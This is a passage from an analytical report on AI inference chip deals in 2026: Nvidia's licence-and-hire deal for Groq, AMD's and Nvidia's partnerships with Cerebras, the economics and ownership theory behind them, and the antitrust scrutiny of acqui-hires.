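This is about a fifth of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue in the quarter to October 2026. Spread over the five years that Nvidia expects the technology to last, it comes to about $4.5 billion a year, or 1% of annual sales at the current pace.

The target could be higher than in the simple calculation, because the LPX might earn a lower margin than Nvidia's GPUs and some customers might buy it with money they would otherwise have spent on GPUs. Nvidia would also want to make a profit on its $17 billion, not just recover it.

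| Assumption | LPX sales needed |
|---|---|
| 75% gross margin | $22.7 billion |
| 60% gross margin | $28.3 billion |
| 75% margin, 10% annual return over five years | about $30 billion |
| 75% margin, half of the sales replace GPU sales | $45.3 billion |

But the LPX may also help Nvidia sell GPUs, because a customer who would otherwise have bought fast inference elsewhere might buy a Vera Rubin rack as well. Nvidia could then recover part of the price from GPU sales, and the LPX would need to bring in less than the table suggests.

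Nvidia can afford for the deal to fail. Its operations generated $50.3 billion of cash in the April quarter, so the $17 billion deal cost about a month's cash flow. It spent $19.3 billion on share buybacks in the same quarter. Even if the LPX failed and Nvidia got nothing for its money, the loss would hardly affect its ability to develop GPUs. Little of the loss might show up as a write-off. Nvidia would probably have to write off what was left of the $2.5 billion of technology, but it recorded the goodwill in its Compute & Networking business, and accounting rules require it to test goodwill against the value of that whole business, not one product.

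### Is the market for fast inference large enough?

Nvidia doesn't appear to have published sales figures for the LPX, and there seems to be no reliable public estimate of how much customers will spend on very fast inference, which BNN Bloomberg describes as the premium end of the inference market. The best available evidence comes from Cerebras, because fast inference is most of its business.

Cerebras's sales support the view that the market is too small to justify what Nvidia paid. The company expects about $950 million in 2026 core revenue, which excludes certain accounting adjustments. At that rate, it would take 24 years to reach $22.7 billion in sales. Cerebras plans to more than triple its revenue in 2027, but at about $2.9 billion a year, it would still need eight years.

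Existing orders suggest a much larger market. Wheatley reports that Cerebras alone had a backlog of $26 billion at the end of September, which is more than Nvidia needs to sell under the simplest assumption.

However, most of this backlog seems to come from OpenAI. In its prospectus, Cerebras (2026) valued their January contract at more than $20 billion for 750 megawatts of computing, so OpenAI could account for as much as four-fifths of the total. The backlog grew by only about $0.6 billion in the third quarter, and Wheatley notes a concern that Cerebras's deals with Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft are small. The OpenAI contract may also be a poor guide to hardware sales, because customers of Cerebras's cloud pay for electricity and buildings as well as machines, and Nvidia would receive only the part spent on machines.

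Nvidia could probably recover its money if two or three more customers wanted fast inference at OpenAI's scale and chose the LPX. If OpenAI's demand turns out to be exceptional, LPX sales alone might never cover the price, and Nvidia would have to recover the rest through the GPU sales the deal protects. Cerebras's backlog makes the first outcome plausible, but it is weak evidence of a broad market.

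### What AMD pays for its partnership

AMD has disclosed no payment to Cerebras for the partnership. It probably receives money instead, for the Helios racks that Cerebras installs. AMD's main expense is engineering time, though far less than designing a processor would take. Its software has to pass the KV cache to Cerebras's wafers and keep doing so with each new generation of GPUs.

AMD's larger cost is the profit it gives up. Customers of the joint service pay Cerebras, which keeps any margin on the decode hardware. AMD earns its usual margin on the GPUs, but if most of the value of a fast answer comes from the decode hardware, AMD gets the less valuable part of the sale.

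AMD has not given up much profit so far. In August, Cerebras forecast a core gross margin of 41% to 43% for the year. On revenue of $950 million, that is roughly $400 million in gross profit from all its customers, and AMD could have claimed only a fraction of it with its own decode chip. If Cerebras does triple its revenue in 2027 at a similar margin, its gross profit would be about $1.2 billion. The partnership therefore looks very cheap while the market is small, but it costs AMD more in lost profit as the market grows.

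TechRadar's contrast between the $20 billion deal and AMD's partnership also leaves out AMD's purchase of Taalas, which AMD announced the following week. If AMD wants to sell a fast chip under its own name, it has to pay for that separately from the partnership.

### What buying Cerebras would have cost

AMD could in principle have bought Cerebras outright. The price would have depended heavily on the date. Cerebras's shares began trading at $185 in May, were above $220 in July when AMD announced the partnership, and had fallen to about $100 by the end of November.

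Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems sets terms for $3.4 billion IPO* (2026) valued the company at $35.7 billion at $120 a share, which implies about 298 million shares. This fully diluted count includes shares that employees and others have the right to acquire. A buyer would generally have to pay for those too, although the total would be slightly lower because some holders must pay to exercise their rights. Buyers of listed companies also usually offer more than the market price, so the last column assumes 30% more.

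| Date in 2026 | Share price | Fully diluted value | Price with a 30% premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, initial offering | $185 | $55 billion | $72 billion |
| July, AMD partnership | about $220 | $66 billion | $85 billion |
| 30 November | about $100 | $30 billion | $39 billion |
| 1 December, close | about $117 | $35 billion | $45 billion |

The November price is calculated from Inquisitr's *Cerebras shares jump more than 19% on multiyear AI inference deal* (2026), which put the shares at $126.11 the next morning, up 26.67% on news of the Nvidia partnership. They closed up 17.29%, according to Yicai's *Cerebras与英伟达达成AI推理合作，股价大涨17.29%* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's lower market value of $24.19 billion for 30 November appears to count only the roughly 243 million shares Cerebras has already issued.

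A buyer would also have acquired Cerebras's cash and short-term investments, which totalled $8.6 billion at the end of June, and its debt of about $0.9 billion. Net of that cash and debt, buying Cerebras in July would have cost AMD about $77 billion, more than four times what Nvidia paid for Groq's technology and staff. At its third-quarter pace, AMD's data-centre business would take more than two years to bring in that much revenue. A deal of that size would have used about four and a half months of Nvidia's cash flow.

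AMD would probably have had to pay for Cerebras largely in shares, as it did for the chipmaker Xilinx in 2022, and that would have been unattractive for its shareholders. At the beginning of December, investors valued Cerebras at 53 times its expected earnings for the next 12 months and AMD at 25 times, according to BNN Bloomberg. Even without paying a premium, AMD would have received less than half as much expected profit as it gave away with each dollar of shares.

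Cerebras's shareholders would also have had to agree. Its Class B shares carry 20 votes each and, according to an estimate in the prospectus, would account for 99.2% of all votes after the offering, so an offer that appealed only to the public shareholders would have failed.

AMD might have paid less if it had copied the Groq deal, licensing Cerebras's technology and hiring its engineers instead of buying the whole company. But Cerebras had just agreed to supply OpenAI with 750 megawatts of its machines and would have struggled to do that without its engineers, so its owners would probably have wanted nearly the full price of the company.

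The best time for AMD to buy Cerebras would have been before the listing. In February, investors put $1 billion into Cerebras at a valuation of about $23 billion. At the same 30% premium, AMD would have paid about $30 billion, still much more than Nvidia paid in the Groq deal.

### AMD's stake in Cerebras

AMD was one of those February investors, so it had put money into Cerebras months before it announced the partnership. Cerebras (2026) named AMD as a participant in the Series H funding round, and the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) says it represented AMD in the deal.

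Neither company appears to have disclosed the size of AMD's stake. Investors in the round bought about 4.3% of Cerebras ($1 billion ÷ $23 billion). AMD was one of at least nine, including Tiger Global, which led the round, so it probably spent a few hundred million dollars at most. It is also unclear whether AMD still owns the shares. Early investors usually agree not to sell for about six months after a listing, so AMD most likely still held them in July but may have been free to sell by mid-November.

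If AMD has kept the shares, they return a little of the decode profit it gives up. A 1% stake would entitle it to about 1% of whatever Cerebras earns, which helps but is no substitute for selling its own chip. The investment also gave AMD a reason to want Cerebras to succeed, even in deals with AMD's competitors. On 1 December, for example, a 1% stake would have gained about $40 million because Cerebras had signed an agreement with Nvidia.

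### Cerebras pays for the machines

Nvidia sells its LPX racks, so a cloud company such as Nebius pays for the equipment and takes the risk that too few people will use it. In AMD's partnership, Cerebras takes that risk because it has to find buildings and electricity, make the wafers and install the Helios racks before customers pay for most of the answers.

Cerebras spent $549 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, before it announced its partnership with AMD. That was nearly three times as much as a year earlier. Its obligations under long-term leases more than doubled over the same six months, to $569 million. By August it had more than 600 megawatts of data-centre capacity running or under contract for delivery by the end of 2027.

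New shareholders have provided most of the financing. The May offering raised $6.2 billion after underwriting fees, and the February round raised $1.0 billion. Cerebras also took a $1.0 billion working-capital loan from OpenAI, its largest source of future orders. Cerebras can borrow up to $850 million more from a group of banks, and said it would use part of that money to expand its data centres (Cerebras, 2026).

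Cerebras's $8.6 billion would cover about seven years of investments and operating losses at the pace of the first half. The company seems to expect to spend much faster. Wheatley reports that Feldman, its chief executive, said in November that it was evaluating further ways to finance its growth.

Cerebras's profits will not cover much of this soon. Its adjusted operating loss, which excludes stock compensation, was 14% of revenue in the third quarter, compared with the loss of about 24% it had forecast. Its finances are improving, but it earns much less on each sale than Nvidia does, with a core gross margin of 41% in the second quarter.

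Even that figure leaves out the cost of the warrants that Cerebras gives to large customers, including Amazon. Accounting rules treat the warrants as discounts, which Cerebras's existing shareholders ultimately pay for. These discounts reduced reported revenue by $44 million in the second quarter, leaving the hardware business with a gross profit of only $1 million on sales of $54 million. At the end of June, Cerebras still had about $1.1 billion of customer warrants on its balance sheet, which it will subtract from revenue in future years.

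Cerebras does have one cost advantage. Its wafers need no HBM, which is in short supply, and they use an older manufacturing process than the most advanced chips. Feldman told analysts that long waits and higher prices for GPUs were an opportunity for Cerebras. Cerebras gives up a little of this advantage by partnering with AMD, since each Helios rack contains 31 TB of HBM, though it probably won't need many racks.

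The people who bought Cerebras shares at $185 have lost the most so far. They invested about $6.4 billion, and by 30 November their shares were worth about $3.4 billion. The Nvidia announcement the next day added back roughly $0.6 billion. If demand for fast answers falls short, Cerebras will still owe rent on its data centres and repayments on its loans, while AMD will already have been paid for the racks.

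## Who controls the technology: exclusivity, dependence and Nvidia's own deal with Cerebras

Cerebras carries most of the financial risk in AMD's partnership but kept its freedom to work with other companies. On 1 December 2026 it announced a similar arrangement with Nvidia, AMD's main rival.

### What Nvidia and Cerebras announced

Nvidia and Cerebras describe their agreement as a "multiyear strategic collaboration". Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 racks process the prompts (prefill) and Cerebras's CS-3 systems generate the answers (decode), the same split as in AMD's partnership with Cerebras. Nvidia says that deployments in customers' own data centres have begun, and that Cerebras Cloud will offer the system before the end of the year.

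Nvidia and Cerebras plan to add Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks and Cerebras's next two systems, the CS-4 and CS-5, in 2027. They are also exploring NVLink Fusion and MGX, Nvidia's open standard for rack design, and, according to The News International's *NVIDIA and Cerebras team up on disaggregated AI inference for agents* (2026), looking at the attention-FFN split. Exploring these steps doesn't commit either company to them, but they would tie the companies' machines together much more closely than a cache transfer once per turn does.

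The companies did not disclose a price. Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026) points out that they also gave no speed or power figures and named no customers.

Cerebras's shares closed about 17% higher that day, and Nvidia's rose around 3% during trading. Tom O'Malley, an analyst at Barclays, wrote that the deal helped disprove the view that Cerebras's product was "a flash in the pan", and that it would open up a larger group of customers, Inquisitr reports. The investment site GuruFocus was more cautious, saying that the deal validated the technology but had not yet produced revenue. AMD doesn't appear to have responded publicly, and neither AMD nor Cerebras seems to have said that their partnership has changed.

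### What is left of the July comparison

In July, AMD had a partnership with Cerebras and Nvidia had its Groq purchase. Nvidia has since partnered with Cerebras too, and its disclosed agreement is broader than AMD's.

| | AMD and Cerebras | Nvidia and Cerebras |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 23 July 2026 | 1 December 2026 |
| The companies' own description | "Technical partnership" | "Multiyear strategic collaboration" |
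| Prefill machine | Helios | GB300 NVL72, with Vera Rubin NVL72 planned for 2027 |
| Decode machine | Wafer-Scale Engine, with no later model named | CS-3, with CS-4 and CS-5 planned for 2027 |
| Where customers can get it | Cerebras Cloud first | Cerebras Cloud and customers' own data centres |
| Performance figure at announcement | Up to five times the output per watt of wafers alone | None |

The difference in where customers can get the system probably hurts AMD most. A cloud company that wants to run very fast agents in its own data centers can now install Cerebras wafers beside Nvidia's GPUs, using a design both suppliers support. AMD and Cerebras have announced nothing equivalent. AMD promised "a differentiated platform" for very fast inference, but a little over four months later Cerebras was offering much the same thing with Nvidia's GPUs.

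AMD is ahead of Nvidia in that its GPUs have been doing the prefill for one model in Cerebras's shared service since mid-November, and Cerebras has published a measured gain from them. Helios is also newer than Nvidia's GB300 and has about 50% more memory, so AMD may win prefill work on performance or price, but it has to compete with Nvidia for that work in its partner's data centres.

Cerebras no longer seems to need its partnership with AMD more than AMD does. It can get prefill machines from Amazon, AMD or Nvidia, while AMD has only one partner with a fast decode machine that already runs very large models. TechRadar had suggested in July that Cerebras might need the partnership more, because Cerebras's shares had fallen a long way since their first day of trading.

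Nvidia was still interested in a partner after buying Groq's technology. Within a year of paying $17 billion for that SRAM design, it partnered with Cerebras for another.

### Nobody has an exclusive deal

Groq can license its technology to other companies, and Cerebras can evidently work with several GPU suppliers. Neither AMD nor Nvidia appears to have announced any restriction on whom Cerebras may work with next.

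Amazon came closest to claiming exclusivity. In March it said that its cloud business was the first cloud provider for Cerebras's disaggregated system and that the system was "available exclusively through Amazon Bedrock". Four months later Cerebras announced its own cloud service with AMD, so the exclusivity most likely covered only the version that uses Amazon's Trainium chips. In August, Cerebras added a partnership with Callosum, a London software company, for inference on mixed hardware (Cerebras, 2026).

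AMD could have asked Cerebras not to work with Nvidia, but it would have had to compensate Cerebras for losing access to data centres that already run Nvidia's GPUs, which make up most of the market. Cerebras was unlikely to agree to this in a partnership for which AMD has disclosed no payment.

Nvidia's non-exclusive licence from Groq protects Nvidia better than the Cerebras partnership protects AMD, because Nvidia also hired the people who can make the licence useful. This gives Nvidia exclusivity in practice, which may last for years but depends on those people staying.

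### Why partner for something Nvidia already has?

One possible reason is that the LPX is not good enough for some of customers' work. Ian Buck of Nvidia said that the Cerebras system provides "long-context, extremely low-latency inference", and an SRAM machine runs short of memory when contexts are long. Cerebras has also published a speed for a frontier model, which Nvidia has not yet done for the LPX.

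However, Nvidia has the attention-FFN split for long contexts, and a Cerebras wafer has only about a third of an LPX rack's SRAM. The LPX also kept its speed with 100,000-token prompts in the Artificial Analysis test, though on a small model. The main evidence for a shortfall is therefore a missing result, which may just be late because the LPX entered full production only in August.

The two products could also be meant for different customers. Nvidia presents the LPX as a companion to Vera Rubin, whereas the Cerebras system starts with the older GB300. An operator with GB300 racks could add wafers without waiting for new GPUs. Nvidia and Cerebras say their system is for "the premium range of the inference market".

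That market has room for several products. SRAM machines promise a better trade-off between speed and the number of users served, as SemiAnalysis' *cerebras faster tokens please* explains. Some customers will pay for the highest speed, and others will choose a middle speed at a lower price. But Nvidia hasn't said which customers it expects to choose the LPX and which Cerebras's wafers, and it advertises both for agents. The two will overlap more in 2027, when Cerebras's systems are due to work with Vera Rubin as well.

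It is more plausible that Nvidia wants to sell the prefill machine no matter who makes the decode machine. In January, before Nvidia presented the LPX, OpenAI agreed to take 750 megawatts of computing from Cerebras. Nvidia could no longer win that decode work, and without its own Cerebras deal it might have lost the prefill work to AMD or Amazon.

The sums involved are small for Nvidia. Voltgrid News gives a rating of 135 kilowatts for a GB300 rack. Suppose that GPUs took up a fifth of the 600 megawatts of data-centre capacity that Cerebras had running or under contract in August:

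120,000 kilowatts ÷ 135 kilowatts per rack ≈ 890 racks

At a few million dollars each, those racks would bring in about as much as Nvidia earns in two or three days. Keeping AMD from becoming the usual GPU supplier for Cerebras's customers is probably worth more to Nvidia. In *엔비디아, 'AI칩 경쟁사' 세레브라스와도 동맹*, 박 (2026) similarly sees the deal as a way for Nvidia to strengthen its lead in inference by working with a competitor.

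Cerebras has a simpler motive, which is to avoid depending on one GPU maker. It designed its cache-transfer software to work with other companies' machines, and in August it presented its AMD and Amazon partnerships side by side as proof of its lead in disaggregated inference. If AMD's Helios racks arrive late or cost too much, Cerebras can now install Nvidia's. This motive is compatible with any of the explanations for why Nvidia wanted the deal.

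### When a partner can exploit a commitment

Oliver Williamson argued in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) that the more specialised two companies' investments in a deal are, the stronger the case for putting both under one owner instead of relying on a contract. Before signing, a company can choose among several partners, but afterwards it may spend money on equipment or software that is useful only with the partner it chose. No contract covers every event, so the partner can wait for a gap and then demand better terms, knowing that the company would lose its investment by leaving. Economists call this problem hold-up.

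AMD faces little risk of hold-up because it can sell Helios racks to anyone, and the software that connects them to Cerebras's wafers is a small part of its work. Williamson's theory therefore suggests that a contract was enough, and that AMD was right not to buy Cerebras for around $77 billion.

The theory also supports Nvidia's purchase. The attention-FFN split ties GPUs and LPUs together so closely that much of the network and software connecting them would be useless without both. If Groq had kept control of the chip, it could have asked for more money once Nvidia had designed racks around it.

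But hold-up poorly describes what happened to AMD, because Cerebras made a similar agreement with Nvidia instead of exploiting AMD's commitment. Cerebras could do this easily because it and AMD hadn't tied their machines closely together. That protects AMD from hold-up, but it also makes AMD easy to replace.

Hold-up could become a risk for Cerebras if its work with Nvidia goes further. If Cerebras designed a future system around NVLink Fusion, which Nvidia controls, Nvidia could later charge more for the technology or delay support for the next wafer. Dynamo poses less risk because it is open source, so Cerebras could keep using and changing its own copy. Cerebras can also switch GPU suppliers fairly easily as long as the caches travel over ordinary Ethernet.

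### Who decides what the contract leaves open

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), also assume that contracts can't cover everything. They define ownership of an asset as holding its residual rights of control, meaning the right to decide how to use it in situations the contract doesn't cover. These rights affect how much each side invests, because each side anticipates later bargaining.

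Suppose AMD could spend $100 million adapting its next GPU to Cerebras's wafers, and this would raise the two companies' joint profit by $160 million. Together they would gain $60 million. If the contract doesn't say how to divide the profit, and the companies later split it equally, AMD gets:

$160 million ÷ 2 − $100 million = −$20 million

AMD would therefore not make the investment, although it would be worthwhile for the two companies together. If AMD owned Cerebras, it could keep the whole $160 million and would go ahead.

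But if AMD owned Cerebras, Cerebras's managers would have less reason to pursue their own ideas, because AMD could decide what happened to the results. Grossman and Hart conclude that control should go to the side whose investment matters more. In this partnership that is probably Cerebras, whose wafer is much harder to replace than AMD's prefill machine. An AMD-owned Cerebras would also have had trouble persuading Nvidia or Amazon to work with it.

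The July announcement didn't cover who gets the wafers when there are too few, or which company's GPUs will run a new model first. Cerebras owns the wafers and the cloud, so unless a private contract settles these points, Cerebras decides. Nvidia makes the same decisions for the LPX, including which clouds get the first racks and which models its compiler engineers support.

The theory fits the Groq deal less well because Grossman and Hart were mainly concerned with assets that a company can own. Most of Nvidia's money went on people and their future work, and it can't own people. Hart and John Moore partly fill this gap in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990), where they argue that an owner has influence over people by controlling the assets they need for their work. An engineer who left Nvidia would lose access to its newest LPUs, its compiler and the GPUs they work with.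 But Groq can still decide who else may license the original technology, an important right that Nvidia would have if it owned Groq.

### Who earns the profit

David Teece, in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), asked why inventors often earn less from an invention than other companies do. He argued that the answer depends on how easily others can copy the invention and on who controls the "complementary assets" needed to bring it to customers, such as factories, sales staff and repair services. One of his examples is EMI, the British company that introduced the CT scanner but later lost the market to companies such as General Electric, which were better placed to sell and service medical machines.

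Groq's history fits Teece's theory well, because Nvidia had the complementary assets that Groq lacked. Groq still got a very high price, which the theory can explain because Groq's chip and compiler are hard to copy.

Cerebras also has a product that is hard to copy, and it needs prefill machines to make the best use of that product. Three companies can supply those machines, so none of them should be able to take most of the profit. On this reasoning, AMD brought the less valuable half to the partnership, and the Nvidia deal made that half easier to replace.

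The profit margins fit less well. Cerebras's gross margin is only a little over half of Nvidia's. Customers want Nvidia's GPUs for training and many other jobs, so Nvidia can charge a high price even where its GPU is the replaceable part. Cerebras's margin also reflects the cost of running a young cloud business, and it may improve as the company grows.

Teece also advised innovators to keep their designs flexible until an industry settles on a standard one. Fast decode has no standard design yet. It could settle on wafers, on LPUs that share each layer with GPUs, or on chips with the model built in, like Taalas's. This uncertainty favours AMD's smaller bets over one very large purchase, although Nvidia can afford several large bets.

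### Cerebras's few large customers

Two customers in Abu Dhabi, the technology group G42 and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, provided about 86% of Cerebras's revenue in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO*. Total revenue was $510 million, so all other customers provided about $71 million.

OpenAI has since replaced them as Cerebras's most important customer, accounting for perhaps four-fifths of the company's order backlog. In its latest quarterly filing, Cerebras names OpenAI, G42, the university and Amazon's cloud business among the customers it has to retain. It also has deals with Microsoft and Oracle, but they seem small beside OpenAI's.

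Williamson's theory fits Cerebras's relationship with OpenAI better than it fits either chip deal. Cerebras is leasing buildings and making wafers largely to fulfil one contract. If OpenAI asked to delay or renegotiate, Cerebras would struggle to find another customer of that size quickly. OpenAI lent Cerebras $1 billion, so it would also lose something if Cerebras failed, though much less than Cerebras would.

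The warrants that Cerebras gives to large customers reduced its third-quarter revenue by $36.4 million, 24/7 Wall St. reports. Without that deduction, revenue would have been about 17% higher.

The Nvidia deal could widen Cerebras's customer base over time, but it is no substitute for OpenAI's orders. Four days after the announcement, Prior (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Spending Worries Overshadow Cerebras* that one customer relationship was moving Cerebras's shares more than any technology partnership announced that month.

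AMD shares some of this risk because OpenAI is one of its largest GPU customers. If OpenAI cut its spending, AMD could lose GPU sales just as its decode partner ran short of money.

### AMD's lack of say over Cerebras

AMD's stake in Cerebras is too small to give it real influence, and the July announcement doesn't give it a say in what Cerebras designs next. Nvidia may have somewhat more influence, since its engineers are working with Cerebras on systems including the CS-4 and CS-5.

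Wafers could also be scarce. By August, Cerebras had secured 600 megawatts, less than the 750 it has promised OpenAI alone, although some of OpenAI's capacity may be due later. Cerebras expected to increase its manufacturing capacity more than tenfold in 2026, which should help, but the joint service with AMD has to share the remaining machines with Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia's customers and Cerebras's other customers.

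AMD could reduce this risk by paying to reserve wafers, or by agreeing with Cerebras on a product for customers' own data centres. AMD doesn't appear to have announced either. Taalas gives AMD an alternative that it will control, but so far only for small models.

### Nvidia's reliance on the people it hired

Nvidia controls the LPX but still depends on the compiler engineers who came from Groq. Some could leave once they receive any shares Nvidia promised them for staying. California, where Nvidia has its headquarters, generally doesn't let employers stop staff from joining a competitor.

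The non-exclusive licence makes such departures riskier for Nvidia. Engineers who left couldn't take Nvidia's trade secrets, but their new employer could license Groq's original design, which they already knew. That employer would still start well behind Nvidia. Nvidia doesn't appear to have published how many of Groq's former staff remain, so outsiders can't tell how serious this risk is. Losing a few compiler specialists would probably matter more than losing a famous executive, because every new model and chip generation needs the specialists' work.

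## What each route does to competition

Critics say that by hiring engineers from Groq and licensing its chip, Nvidia took over a competitor without the antitrust review that a merger would have faced. AMD's partnership with Cerebras doesn't appear to have drawn a similar complaint.

### The senators' charge

In February 2026, Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren, Ron Wyden and Richard Blumenthal wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, which enforce federal antitrust law. They called licence-and-hire deals "de facto mergers" and asked the agencies to block or reverse any that broke the law (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Nvidia's deal with Groq was the largest on their list. Microsoft had made a similar deal with the startup Inflection AI in 2024, for about $650 million, and Amazon and Google had made others since.

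The senators also described what can happen to the startup left behind. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and hired its chief executive. Within weeks, Scale had cut 200 jobs, and its largest customer, Google, had left because it now saw Scale as part of a competitor.

Warren and Blumenthal argued in a second letter, sent to Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang on 19 March, that Nvidia had acquired Groq "in all but name" (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They wrote that Nvidia already had about 90% of the market for high-end data-centre GPUs, but that inference chips were a more competitive business in which Groq was an emerging threat. They thought the non-exclusive licence would be worth much less to any other company, because Groq would fall behind in chip design without its key employees.

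This is the strongest part of the senators' case, and Groq's decision to buy its next machines from Nvidia supports it. The senators were less accurate in repeating a press report that Nvidia would get "all of Groq's assets", because Groq kept its cloud business and the right to use its own technology.

The senators also gave an example of harm to a customer. OpenAI had reportedly been considering Groq's chips, but the talks ended after the Nvidia deal, and OpenAI later agreed to use 3 gigawatts of inference capacity from Nvidia. The senators didn't mention that OpenAI had signed its contract with Cerebras in January. OpenAI could still buy fast inference from an independent company, though it had one fewer to bargain with.

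Warren and Blumenthal asked Huang why Nvidia hadn't simply bought Groq, what percentage of Groq's staff it had hired, and whether other companies could still license the chip design. They wanted answers by 3 April. Nvidia doesn't appear to have published any.

### Nvidia's defence

An Nvidia spokesperson called the Groq story "a prime example of the American system working as designed", according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). The spokesperson said the deal promoted innovation, rewarded entrepreneurs and benefited consumers.

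There is a good case for each of these claims. Nvidia had Groq's design in full production within eight months, in a rack that connects to the GPUs many customers already own. On its own, Groq might have taken much longer to reach those customers, or never reached them. In September 2026, NAAG, the association of American state attorneys general, published an article on licence-and-hire deals that accepts this kind of argument in principle. Licensing can help bring a technology to market, and engineers who change employers can speed up innovation. A rule that stopped them from moving would also hurt the engineers.

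Nvidia's $17 billion was about two and a half times the $6.9 billion valuation Groq announced with its September 2025 funding round. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* gives a valuation of $3.5 billion, but the company's own figure is more reliable. A payout this large gives investors a reason to back the next chip startup. Cerebras raised $1 billion within two months of the deal, so investors evidently weren't scared away from Nvidia's remaining competitors.

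Nvidia can also point out that Groq still runs its cloud and remains free to license its chip design to Nvidia's competitors.

The claim about rewards is the most contested, because some of Groq's former engineers are suing over how its board divided the money. It also does little to address the senators' concerns, because a startup's owners usually do well when a dominant company buys it, so their gains are not evidence that customers will benefit.

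### The official inquiries

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said on 16 January 2026 that the agency was starting to examine such deals "to make sure they are not an attempt to get around" merger review, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). He was speaking about the practice in general, not just Nvidia.

Other officials were blunter. In March the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, called these deals a "red flag", according to Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026). Later that month the FTC's top antitrust official said they appeared designed solely to avoid merger reporting (Koenig, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*, 2026). In June Ferguson told companies to "stop trying to come up with clever ways to get around the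 antitrust laws", but he also said the FTC was still studying whether its existing powers were enough (MLex, 2026), which suggests the agency was not confident that these deals were already illegal.

On 9 September The New York Times reported that the Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had structured the Groq deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny. Citing two people familiar with the matter, the newspaper said the department had opened its inquiry shortly after the December announcement and had since sent Nvidia a formal request for information. The department could fine Nvidia but was unlikely to try to undo the deal.

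Neither the department nor Nvidia appears to have announced an outcome since. A fine alone would hardly matter to Nvidia. The maximum for failing to notify a merger is a little over $50,000 a day, so a full year would cost less than $20 million, which Nvidia's operations generate in cash in about an hour.

### What the law covers

American law treats two questions separately: whether a deal is legal, and whether the companies have to report it in advance.

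Section 7 of the Clayton Act, as published by GovInfo, prohibits a company from acquiring "the whole or any part" of another's shares or assets where the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". The original 1914 law covered only shares, so companies avoided it by buying a competitor's factories instead. Congress closed that gap in 1950 by adding assets. Critics of licence-and-hire deals believe companies are using them to exploit another gap in the law.

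The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 requires companies to report large acquisitions of voting shares or assets in advance and wait while the agencies review them. The basic threshold for 2026 is $133.9 million. The Groq deal was worth about 127 times that, but the threshold applies only if the buyer is acquiring shares or assets.

The FTC's staff treat a licence as an asset only if it excludes everyone else, including the company that grants it. In one exchange published by the FTC (2009), a drug company was about to receive exclusive rights to sell a product in the United States, but the staff advised that the licence didn't need reporting because the other company kept the right to manufacture the product. Hiring people doesn't need reporting either. The law firm HSF Kramer concludes in *When is a transaction that avoids HSR a transaction for avoidance* (2026) that Nvidia could therefore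 go ahead without a filing, whatever the price.

A deal that nobody had to report can still violate section 7, and the agencies can challenge it, as FTC commissioner Mark Meador pointed out in January (Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026)). But by the time they do, the engineers have moved and the buyer has seen the designs, so a court would find it much harder to restore the old competitor.

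### Why a non-exclusive licence is a hard case

A non-exclusive licence on its own usually helps competition. If Groq had licensed its design to Nvidia, AMD and three others, and kept its engineers, customers would have had more suppliers. The possible harm comes from combining the licence with Nvidia's hiring of Groq's engineers. However, the law doesn't treat employees as assets that one company can buy from another. The Clayton Act says that human labour "is not a commodity or article of commerce", a line Congress wrote to protect trade unions.

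The government could try to treat the licence and the hiring as one transaction. An FTC rule requires the agencies to disregard any device meant to avoid a filing and to look at the substance of the deal. HSF Kramer argue that the rule doesn't fit the Groq deal, because in past cases the buyer had hidden or delayed a real purchase. In 2016, for example, Canon paid Toshiba $6.1 billion for its medical business before reporting the deal, while a company set up for the deal held the voting shares. Canon and Toshiba later paid $2.5 million each to settle. Nvidia has no such arrangement to take over Groq's shares later.

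After the Canon case, FTC staff proposed a simpler test, under which a deal's structure is acceptable if the benefit that motivated it comes from something other than avoiding or delaying the filing, such as a tax saving. Nvidia could argue that it passes, because it may save about $3 billion in tax by deducting its goodwill. But a buyer can generally get the same deduction by purchasing a startup's assets outright, and Nvidia would have had to report that purchase. The tax saving could explain why Nvidia didn't buy Groq's shares, but not why it chose a non-exclusive licence.

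A better explanation might be that Nvidia didn't want the cloud business. Its biggest customers are cloud companies, which might not have liked their supplier competing with them. Groq needed rights to its technology to keep running that cloud, but Nvidia could have bought the chip business and licensed the technology back.

The most damaging explanation for Nvidia would be that it chose this route for speed. Nvidia waited 13 months to complete its purchase of Mellanox, and in 2022 it gave up trying to buy the chip designer Arm after the FTC sued to block the deal. A similar wait for Groq would have been longer than Nvidia took to get the LPX into full production. Under the staff's test, time saved by skipping the review counts as a benefit of avoiding it. The Justice Department would still need evidence that saving time was Nvidia's motive, which is probably one reason it asked the company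 for information.

The government could also rely on section 7 directly, but it would first have to persuade a court that Nvidia had acquired assets. Nvidia's accounts might help, because they record $14.4 billion of goodwill, which American accounting rules generally allow only when a company has acquired a business. Accountants and antitrust courts define these terms differently, so the goodwill would be useful evidence but not proof.

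The court would then have to predict how Groq would have developed without the deal. According to NAAG's article, section 7 was always meant to allow such predictions. In *General Dynamics* (1974), the Supreme Court gave little weight to a coal producer's sales because the company had too little uncommitted coal left to compete strongly in the future. A startup may be in the opposite position, with small sales but the staff and technology to become a serious competitor. In a 2023 case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina, an appeals court also accepted that companies can compete over products they haven't yet brought to market.

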